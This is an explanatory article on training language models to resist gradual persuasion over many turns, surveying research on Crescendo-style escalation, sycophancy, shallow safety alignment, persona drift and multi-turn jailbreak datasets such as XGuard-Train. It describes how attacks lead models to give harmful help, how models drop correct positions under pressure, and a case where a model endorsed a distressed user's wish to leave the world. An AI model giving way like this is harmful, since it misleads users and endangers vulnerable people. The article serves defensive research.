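# Training language models to resist gradual persuasion and escalation over many turns

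## What is gradual persuasion, and what does it mean to train against it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that continue text, which companies have trained further to answer users and refuse some requests. Gradual persuasion is the attempt to get such a model, over a long conversation, to do something it would refuse if asked outright. The user may ask for a little more each time, use what the model has already agreed to as an argument for going further, or spend a long time being friendly before asking. One remedy is to train the model on many such conversations, with people or other models playing the user, and reward it for not giving in.

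Suppose a manager asks a model to help draft a reference letter for a former employee, and the model writes a decent one. The manager then asks for stronger praise, and "reliable" becomes "outstanding". Next, the manager asks the model to say the employee stayed three years, when it was two years and seven months. Finally, the manager asks for a line about an Employee of the Year award that the company never gave. Each request goes only slightly past the one before, but the last is a request to lie to a future employer, and a model might well have declined it as an opening message. A strict reader would have stopped at the third request, and deciding where the line falls is part of the difficulty. Honesty is the model's priority in this case, meaning something it should uphold when a user wants otherwise.

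One user message together with the model's reply makes a turn, so the letter takes four turns. The model keeps no separate memory of the first three. Before each reply the software feeds it the conversation again from the beginning, and the model produces its next words from that text. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, has a compact notation for this:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tau_{t-1}, x_t)$$

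Here $x_t$ is the user's newest message, $y_t$ is the reply, and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over possible replies. $\tau_{t-1}$ is everything both sides wrote earlier. Any concession the model makes therefore becomes part of its input on later turns. When the manager brings up the award, the input already contains a letter, written by the model, that says three years. The whole conversation is called a trajectory.

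### Escalation, incremental commitment and rapport-building

Escalation is a sequence of requests in which each goes slightly further than the last, ending in one the model would have refused at the start. It doesn't require the user to argue or be charming. In a discussion of attack detection, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) observes that escalation is hard to catch because no single turn looks unsafe, so a detector has to consider the history. Taken alone, for example, a request for a more enthusiastic letter would raise no concern.

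In incremental commitment, the user gets the model to agree to something small and then uses that agreement as a reason for something larger. For example, a manager might argue that the model already agreed to round up the dates, and that adding an award is no different in kind.

Rapport-building may involve no escalation in the requests. The user creates warmth, trust or dependence until refusing seems unkind or inconsistent. The manager might spend ten messages discussing the employee's terrible year, thank the model for being the only one who has helped, and only then mention the award.

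Real conversations mix the three, but the distinction matters because a training set full of gradually escalating requests may contain hardly any flattery. A model trained on it could learn to resist those requests and still give in to flattery.

Social psychologists have studied something close to incremental commitment in people for sixty years, under the name foot-in-the-door. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had first been asked to display a small safe-driving sign, which almost all of them accepted. The usual explanation is that people infer from their first yes that they are the sort of person who helps with this kind of thing, and act accordingly.

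Later work has found a much smaller effect. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication in two countries, found that in 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and that by 2013 it worked in neither. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled many experiments and found a reliable effect of a little under half a standard deviation when the requests were for helpful acts such as volunteering or giving blood. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, the person must also feel free to refuse and have no outside reason for agreeing to the first request.

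Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 results from studies in which people first did, recalled or imagined something bad, and found no reliable tendency to go on to more of the same. In the letter, rounding up a date and then inventing an award is closer to those cases than to volunteering. So foot-in-the-door describes the order of a persuader's requests well, but it is much weaker evidence about why a language model gives way. Explaining that requires experiments on language models.

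### Giving harmful help and abandoning a position

A model can fail in two ways under this kind of pressure, and researchers mostly study them separately. The first is to give help it should have withheld, which can range from something mild, like the invented award, to instructions for a serious crime. Researchers call a successful attempt to get such help a jailbreak.

In the second failure, the model produces nothing dangerous but abandons a correct position without hearing a new reason. Suppose the manager asks whether it is honest to write three years, and the model correctly answers that it is not quite. The manager disagrees, then disagrees more firmly, then sounds hurt, and by the fifth message the model says three years is perfectly accurate. This is commonly called sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, defines it as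 agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence, and lists it alongside jailbreaks as a distinct problem.

A trainer should want different behavior in the two cases. In the sycophancy case, the model should sometimes change its mind. If the manager produces a contract with an earlier start date, three years may be right, and a model that kept objecting would be stubborn and wrong. When the model has refused to help with a serious crime, a user's reply should much less often change its answer. Training that rewards only firmness would suit such requests, but it would also teach the model to resist valid corrections.

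### How training changes a model's replies

Three methods recur in this field. All of them adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make particular replies to particular conversations more or less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods. A developer collects conversations that each end with the reply the model should give, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more probable. For the letter, one training example would contain all four requests and the first three replies, followed by a final reply that keeps the warm tone, leaves out the award and offers to describe something the employee really did. This trains the model to imitate good replies but never shows it the tempting wrong reply marked as wrong.

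Preference optimisation supplies the wrong reply as well. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train on pairs of replies, one better and one worse, without first building a separate model to score them. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

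where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs in the data. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training began. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less probable a reply $y$ has become relative to that copy, and the loss compares this ratio for the two replies. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the comparison into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the honest letter gains on the dishonest one, and the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round pull hardest on the parameters.

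In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer is often a judge, a model or classifier that labels a reply or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. It samples a group of replies to the same input and compares each score with the group's average:

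$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of reply $i$. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. Suppose the model writes four replies to the award request, and the judge gives 1 to the three that leave the award out and 0 to the one that invents it. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each honest reply gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the dishonest one gets about −1.73. If all four replies had been honest, or all four dishonest, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the exchange, so attacks that always work or never work are useless for training here.

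*DeepSeekMath* tested the method with one score at the end of a solution and with a score for each step. Trainers who work with conversations can likewise score the whole conversation or each turn.

### Training against the strongest attacker

Unlike these methods, adversarial training specifies which conversations to train on, because the developer chooses inputs that make the model fail. The standard mathematical formulation comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates the defence as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change, within a small permitted range, that most increases the classifier's error. In the outer problem, the trainer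 looks for parameters that keep the error low even under that change.

With some relabelling the statement carries over to conversations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\, a)}\big[L(\tau, g)\big]\right]$$

The letter $g$ is a goal, such as getting the award into the letter, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals. An attacker $a$ is a rule for choosing the next message given the goal and the conversation so far, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attackers to defend against. The defender $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. When an attacker with a given goal talks to the defender, they produce a trajectory $\tau$. Both sides' messages are partly random, so the inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible trajectories. $L$ is the loss, for instance 1 if the judge finds that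 the defender gave way and 0 if it did not. The max selects the attacker that causes the highest average loss, and the min selects the parameters that make this highest loss, averaged over goals, as small as possible.

The set $\mathcal{A}$ can include both static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is a prewritten series of user messages that the tester replays regardless of how the model answers. In an adaptive attack, each message depends on the model's last reply, so an attacker who meets resistance over the award can go back and try the dates again. A defender that resists every static attack on file may still give in to a patient person who adapts to its replies.

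In the image setting, no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. Mądry and colleagues searched within that limit by following the slope of the loss. For a handful of pictures, they started the search from 100,000 random points and it ended at nearly the same loss every time, which is why they thought no attack of the same general type would do much better. Conversations can't be bounded this way because there is no agreed measure of how far one manager's wheedling is from another's, and a search over possible users offers no comparable assurance that it has found the worst one. In practice, the trainer replaces the max with one or a few particular attackers. The true worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss against those attackers, so a low loss shows only that the model resists them.

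Even when attacks were limited to a clearly defined set of changes, the results were mixed. Under the strongest attacks they tested, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified more than 89 percent of handwritten digits correctly, but their network for small colour photographs classified only 46 percent correctly.

A defender that refuses everything also solves the min-max problem, because its loss is zero against every attacker in $\mathcal{A}$, but it can't help a manager write an honest letter. Trainers therefore mix in harmless conversations or add a reward for being helpful. The min-max formula doesn't specify how much of each to add, so they have to decide. They also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

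### Attack success rate and safe rate

Two numbers appear throughout the literature. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the judge finds that the defender gave way. The safe rate is the share of test conversations in which the judge finds the defender's reply safe. The two often add up to 100 percent, but they may not if the judge reads different replies for each. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an attack succeeds as soon as the harm score of any reply crosses a threshold. If a model invents the award on the fourth turn and takes it back on the fifth, the attack counts as a success under that rule, but the model would pass a test that looks only at the last reply.

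Ulurmak and Kurban warn that jailbreak success also varies with the assumed attacker, the number of attempts and the judge. The number of attempts alone can outweigh the other factors. If a single attempt works 5 percent of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with twenty attempts succeeds at least once about 64 percent of the time. Two papers can therefore correctly report 5 and 64 percent for the same model.

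The raw attack success rate can be a misleading measure of gradual persuasion, because some models grant the final request without any persuasion. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) accounted for this by sending seven models the same final request twice, once after four earlier messages and once alone. On requests about illegal activities, the earlier messages raised GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate from 0.7 to 33.5 percent, so almost all of its failures depended on the conversation. On offensive content, its rate rose from 88 to 97.4 percent. That final rate is much higher, but it is weak evidence of persuasion because the model rarely refused these requests even when they were sent alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed below 2 percent throughout.

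### From rude chatbots to gradual escalation

Adversarial training came to dialogue research through work on offensive language. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowdworkers earned points for writing messages that they considered unacceptable but that a safety classifier would pass. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those messages. They trained only the classifier, and no chatbot took part in the conversations.

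In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI applied the method to the chatbots themselves. They asked crowdworkers to talk naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into saying something unsafe, and to label each of its replies. The 5,784 conversations ran to 14 messages, or seven turns, and the team used them to train a classifier that reads a message in its context. They also noted that a bot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but far from engaging. For *LaMDA* (2022), Google's dialogue model, crowdworkers likewise held conversations of five to ten turns, in some cases with instructions to provoke the model.

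Although this data was adversarial and multi-turn, most of the pressure in it was blunt. More than 42 percent of the dialogues that Xu and colleagues collected contained at least three unsafe messages or probing questions from the human. A filter that read the user's messages one by one could have flagged many of these, but it would find nothing to flag in the manager's requests about the reference letter until the end.

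Crescendo, an attack by Microsoft researchers, brought gradual escalation to general attention in 2024. In the published version of their paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) report that conversations that began harmlessly and built on the model's own replies defeated leading chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. In a review of such attacks, *THRD* (2026) says developers had designed this safety training primarily for single-turn interactions.

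## Why do models give way over many turns when they refuse the same request at once?

Crescendo succeeds against models that refuse the same request when a user opens with it, so something about the conversation stops them from refusing. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The conversation may change how the model represents the request internally. Safety training may have changed little beyond the opening words of a reply. The model may slip out of its usual character as a helpful assistant. Or the conversations it trained on may have been too short. More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. Which ones apply matters for training, because some imply that training on long conversations would remove the weakness, while others imply that it would only move the weakness elsewhere.

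### Harmful replies that look harmless inside the model

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Researchers call these numbers activations and can often tell from them what kind of text the model is handling. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, during Crescendo attacks. They also studied a version with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output.

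To install circuit breakers, a developer trains the model to minimise

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(R(p,r),\, R_{cb}(p,r))\big)$$

where $p$ is a prompt and $r$ a harmful reply to it. $R$ stands for the original model's activations over that reply, and $R_{cb}$ for those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. The loss therefore disappears once the new activations have nothing left of the old direction, and the model can no longer produce the harmful text normally. A second term keeps its activations on harmless text where they were.

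The model defended with circuit breakers gave way only 3.8 percent of the time on average against single-message attacks that were absent from its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns against it, with twenty attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2 percent succeeded. Against the original model, 64.2 percent succeeded, so the circuit breakers lowered the success rate by only ten points. The 3.8 percent comes from another team using different attacks, but it is hard to attribute a fifty-point gap to those differences.

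To find out what had gone wrong, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and labels each token as part of a harmful or a harmless reply. It learned from 2,400 single-message exchanges of each kind and labelled held-out tokens with at least 99.7 percent accuracy in both versions of the model. (They appear to have split the data token by token, so pieces of the same reply could land on both sides, which would flatter that figure.)

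They applied the probe to five conversations in which Crescendo had worked. In each, they kept the wording of the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model was given. Adding a single earlier turn usually sharply reduced the share of tokens that the probe labelled harmful, and adding more turns tended to reduce it further. The share rose again when they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing. They tentatively suggest that each message in a Crescendo conversation is innocent enough to keep the activations in the region for harmless text, so by the last turn the model has all the context it needs for the harmful reply and nothing has triggered a refusal.

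In one variation on the experiment, pasting each of the five conversations into a single user message gave almost the same readings as the real conversation, so it hardly mattered whether the model's earlier replies appeared as its own words or as text from the user. The usual foot-in-the-door account of incremental commitment, by contrast, depends on people recognising an earlier yes as their own. In another variation, hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and made little difference in others, so the content of those replies sometimes mattered.

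Bullwinkel and colleagues used only five conversations, all with the same attack, and they concede that a probe trained on single exchanges may respond to some difference other than harm. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) make that concern look more serious, because they found what seems to be the opposite in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They tested three models against three automated attacks, including Crescendo, and took activations at the end of the user's message, before the model replied. They subtracted the average activation for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones to get a direction that separates the two. The separation became clearer as the conversations went on, and it was clearest when the model had the full history. But this direction was only weakly aligned with the one that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, so a model could apparently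 represent a conversation as harmful and still comply.

The two results may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probe on single exchanges and took readings from the model's reply, whereas Husieva and Alvarez found their clearest direction using full conversations and took readings from the user's message. The location of the reading seems to matter. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), signs of harm grew clearer as a harmful reply went on, but they showed mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, and much less in the words of the reply itself. On this reading, the signal of harm remains through the conversation, but somewhere that refusals learned from single messages don't depend on.

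The evidence for that is correlational. Husieva and Alvarez point out that the later turns of an attack may be more explicit, which by itself would make them easier to tell apart from harmless ones. Neither study strengthened the harm signal to see whether refusals came back.

### Safety training that stops after the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, answered 68.6 percent of the instructions harmfully. Making it start every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that to 2.1 percent without changing its parameters. Once a refusal has begun, the most likely continuation in ordinary text is more refusal.

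Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing a few opening words. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured, at each position $k$, how far the safety-trained model's prediction of the next token differed from the base model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

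Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer already written. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models' predictions match and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained models continue, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over half as the supplied part grew longer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

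Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would end up this way. A model tends to continue a reply the way it began. Given the start of a refusal, a base model already predicts the rest fairly well, and training changes little where predictions are already good. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction there, which governs how much that token can change the parameters, is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this limit is about $0.14C$. In the real models they measured, however, the probabilities levelled off at around one half, where the limit is $C$ and restricts nothing. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case of a tendency that real models show more weakly.

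Another reason, according to Qi and colleagues, is that human-written training examples rarely show a model starting to comply with a harmful request and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the scorer has almost nothing to penalise.

A long conversation can lead a model to open its reply with compliant words without anyone forcing them. After three revisions of the reference letter, "Here's the updated version" is a natural way to begin the fourth, and a refusal would break the pattern. If safety training mainly affects the first few words, a conversation that makes a compliant opening more likely would remove much of the training's effect. This is an inference, since the experiments tested single replies, not persuasion over several turns. The circuit-breaker result also suggests that shallow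 alignment is at most part of the explanation. Crescendo got past circuit breakers more than half the time, even though they act on activations throughout a harmful reply and so don't depend on how it opens.

Safety training can be made to affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard DPO on three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total, and average suppression between positions 20 and 100 of the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also became harder to push into unsafe replies by forcing their opening words. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who worked on the study with Qi, says deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead makes use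 of the concentration of safety training's effects in the first tokens by having the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies.

### Drifting out of the assistant's character

After its initial training on text, a model can write in the voice of almost any character. Later training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for that character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and examined whether conversations could move the models away from it.

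Researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its activations over the replies for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the assistant gives a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that point. When the researchers pushed activations toward the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that cast them as harmful characters. Pushing the other way made them more likely to claim to be someone else.

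Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, even though the simulated users were not attempting a jailbreak. In one conversation, a distressed simulated user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model was cautious at first but eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

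A model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on the latest user message, rather than on momentum from earlier drift. The content of that message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. A long emotional conversation probably keeps the model away from the assistant end because one emotional message follows another. Ordinary requests can also bring it back. In one test, Qwen was playing a dealer in inside information and answering unethical questions. After several requests for practical explanations, it had returned to the assistant range, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the samples.

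This explanation fits rapport-building much better than escalation. Editing and how-to questions are among the messages that keep a model in its assistant role, and the reference letter conversation contains little else unless the manager starts to confide in the model. A model could add the invented award without leaving that role. Distance from the assistant end is also an imperfect guide to harm. Across many role-play openings in Qwen, it correlated moderately with harmful replies on the next turn, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

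Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in place with a method they call activation capping. At chosen layers, they replace each activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

The vector $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is a floor. Activations above the floor don't change. If the floor is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$, which brings the position up to 5 when $v$ has length 1. The researchers set the floor near the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that gave the model a harmful persona, harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The settings were chosen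 because they did best on these same tests, so some of the gain may not carry over to new prompts. For long conversations, the only evidence is a handful of replayed examples in which the capped model gave safer replies.

Capping changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone, so it isn't training. If the operator turns capping off, the old behaviour returns. Lu and colleagues leave open whether training could keep a model's behaviour as stable as capping does.

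### Conversations unlike the training data

The simplest explanation is that models behave less reliably on inputs unlike their training data. If the examples that taught a model to refuse were mostly one message and one reply, a harmful request on the eighth turn is unlike those examples. The best evidence for this is the circuit-breaker defence, which was trained on single exchanges and held up against new single-message attacks but not against conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of test conversations, also found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single messages grows with the number of turns.

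Neither result isolates the effect of length, because conversations also differ from single messages in content. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted whole conversations into one message, the readings barely changed, which suggests that the number of turns matters less than their content. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, presented to one copy as single messages and to the other at the end of long conversations.

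Scoring every turn shows more clearly how positions change. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user who spent five turns either pressing an assistant for its opinion or arguing for a side, on subjects from vaccines to Brazilian pension reform. For each reply in 300 sampled conversations, a judge decided whether the assistant agreed with a given claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or declined to engage. Of the 289 conversations with a valid verdict on every turn, 31.5 percent kept the same verdict throughout. In 44.0 percent of those where the user argued for a side, the assistant's position didn't match the user's at the start but did by the end.

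The 31.5 percent figure overstates how often assistants abandoned a position, because the most common changes were from neutral to agreeing or disagreeing. A user who took no side but kept asking for an opinion nearly always got one by the fourth turn. The judge also added some instability, changing 8 percent of its verdicts when the researchers reworded its instructions. Unfamiliar conversation length can't explain all the giving way, since some of it happened in the first reply. When a user with a declared view argued with the assistant, the share of replies on the user's side was already 41 percent on the first turn and reached 78 percent by the fifth. When such a user pressed for an opinion instead, the share rose from 22 to 71 percent.

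Two of the 13 assistants tested mostly resisted users' arguments. The median assistant sided with whichever view the user argued for on 78.9 percent of topics, compared with 23.7 percent for Kimi K2 and 7.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that giving way results from training and isn't inevitable. They compared finished models, so they can't identify which part of the training was responsible.

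Under repeated pressure, a model can become less assertive about facts and more assertive in correcting myths. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) exposed three small open models to five turns of mounting scepticism about climate science. Llama-3.1-8B's average assertiveness hardly changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of established facts weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of climate myths hardened by 0.50. Qwen2.5-7B weakened overall and Mistral-7B became firmer. Cheon used few questions per condition, so the sizes are rough. Still, if longer conversations simply wore the training away, facts and corrections should have weakened together. A single-message test would also have been misleading, because one sceptical message made Llama firmer on both.

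### What the explanations predict about multi-turn training

If models give way because their training data has too few multi-turn conversations, adding more should work, at least for the kinds added. Evidence from the models' internals is also encouraging. Husieva and Alvarez found that models already represent the harm internally; if so, training only has to connect that signal to refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the signal fades. In that case training has to teach the model to recognise harm in context, which is harder, but conversations are the right training data for it.

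It is less certain how far the benefit would spread. Husieva and Alvarez found that the directions for harm were most alike in Crescendo and ActorAttack, which approaches its goal through a network of related characters. The direction for X-Teaming, which plans a strategy before the conversation begins, was comparatively unrelated to both. Directions from one attack also worked less well on another. If learned refusals follow the same pattern, a model trained on Crescendo might improve against ActorAttack but remain weak against X-Teaming.

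If alignment is shallow, adding thousands of training conversations that each end in a refusal would mostly move the weakness. Lyu and colleagues' argument implies that the training signal would concentrate on the opening words of that last refusal, since the rest follows almost automatically. The model would learn to start refusing on the fourth turn, but a user who got it past the opening would meet as little resistance as before. Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In the letter example, a model trained this way would break off before the award even after it had started typing the revised version.

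If persona drift is the cause, training on escalating technical requests might do nothing for a model talking to a lonely user, because such requests include few of the messages that move a model along the Assistant Axis. The training data would also need emotional and philosophical conversations. These might not have to be very long, since the model's position on the axis depends heavily on the latest message.

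## Where do the training conversations come from?

To train a model to resist gradual persuasion, a developer needs thousands of conversations in which a user persuades a model to change its position. People can write them, a script can generate them from a template, several models can plan and act them out together, or the developer can train one model as the attacker. These methods differ widely in cost and in the kinds of persuasion they put into the data.

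### People and scripts

Skilled people produce the strongest attacks, but their data is also the most expensive. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues employed experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each had up to 30 minutes to talk a specially defended version of Llama-3-8B into one harmful behaviour. If the first attacker failed, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o made the final check. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

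The red-teaming produced 537 conversations containing 2,912 user messages. A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take one person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, not counting failed attempts or reviewers' time. The red-teamers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, so the data covers a fairly narrow range of persuaders.

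Once a template is written, each new conversation takes almost no work to produce. Kumarappan and Mujoo had GPT-5 list 100 categories of illegal activity and ten specific activities in each, then put each activity into the same five-message script, which moves from general questions to the harmful request. A second script covered 500 offensive topics. They built these 1,500 scenarios for testing, but a developer could make training data the same way.

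They report that 98.4 percent of the scenarios are unique and that the average similarity between them is only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the similarity measure gives little weight to words that occur in most documents, so it largely ignores the fixed wording that scenarios share when they come from the same template. The scenarios cover many topics but follow only two plots, so a model trained on them could do well by learning to recognise those plots. They also report escalation in 96.2 percent of conversations, but they measured the complexity of the messages, which doesn't show that each request was more harmful than the last.

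### XGuard-Train: several models share the work

Cooperating models produce more varied conversations than a script and cost far less than human attackers. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used them to build XGuard-Train, a public training set of about 30,000 conversations. They sampled 10,000 harmful behaviours from an existing collection, WildJailbreak, covering 13 risk categories such as financial crime, privacy violations and misinformation. Each behaviour serves as a seed, the goal that the attacker pursues in a conversation.

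A planner model reads the seed and writes two to five plans. Each plan specifies who the user claims to be, the setting, the general approach and how the conversation should move, turn by turn, from a neutral subject to the goal. In the main experiments, the planner worked in batches and had access to its earlier plans, which was meant to keep it from repeating ideas.

The attacker, a separate model, turns a plan into messages, adapting each one to the target's last reply. The targets for XGuard-Train were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. A verifier scores every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance with the seed request). If the score stays the same or rises, the attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, another component rewords the message and tries again. When a plan runs out of steps, the planner can extend it, up to a limit on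 turns.

The result was 30,695 conversations, about three per seed, with an average length of 5.10 turns. Each recorded a successful attack. To turn them into training data, Rahman and colleagues gave a model the seed, the conversation and the harmful last reply, and asked it to write a replacement that explained why the request was unsafe, withheld the harmful information and fit the flow of the conversation. They left the earlier replies unchanged. These can include replies that scored 3 or 4, because an attack counts as successful only at a score of 5.

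The user's side of each conversation is still a working attack, so publishing the data also publishes the attacks. The team asks anyone who downloads the data to agree to use it only for research and defence.

### SafeMTData: smaller and less varied

The main public set before XGuard-Train was SafeMTData. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built it from 600 harmful instructions using ActorBreaker, which other papers call ActorAttack. The attack's related characters can include books and organisations as well as people. One model drafts the whole conversation, including predicted replies from the target, and then sends its messages to the real target. The main text describes 1,680 training examples, while an appendix describes collecting 1,000 successful conversations. XGuard-Train has about 18 times the larger number. Conversations in the two sets are almost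 equally long, with SafeMTData averaging 5.08 turns.

To compare variety, Rahman and colleagues converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how far apart these were on average:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, and the sum runs over all pairs among $n$ texts. Identical texts score 0, and texts whose embeddings are at right angles score 1. Attack plans from X-Teaming averaged 0.702, against 0.278 for ActorBreaker. These scores aren't quite comparable, because an X-Teaming plan includes a persona, a setting and an approach, while the ActorBreaker texts include only an actor and its relation to the goal. The messages actually sent scored 0.466 for X-Teaming and 0.288 for ActorBreaker, a smaller but still substantial gap.

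The variety of training conversations may well matter more than their number. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 of their conversations plus ordinary instruction data, the success rate of their own attack fell from 78 to 34 percent. Using all 1,680 conversations, which were of the same type, lowered it only to 32 percent.

Embeddings measure only some kinds of variety. The sample plans in *X-Teaming* include a film director, a journalist and a museum curator. The plans' embeddings may be far apart, but all three use the same tactic, giving a professional reason for asking.

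### Trained attackers and conversations with images

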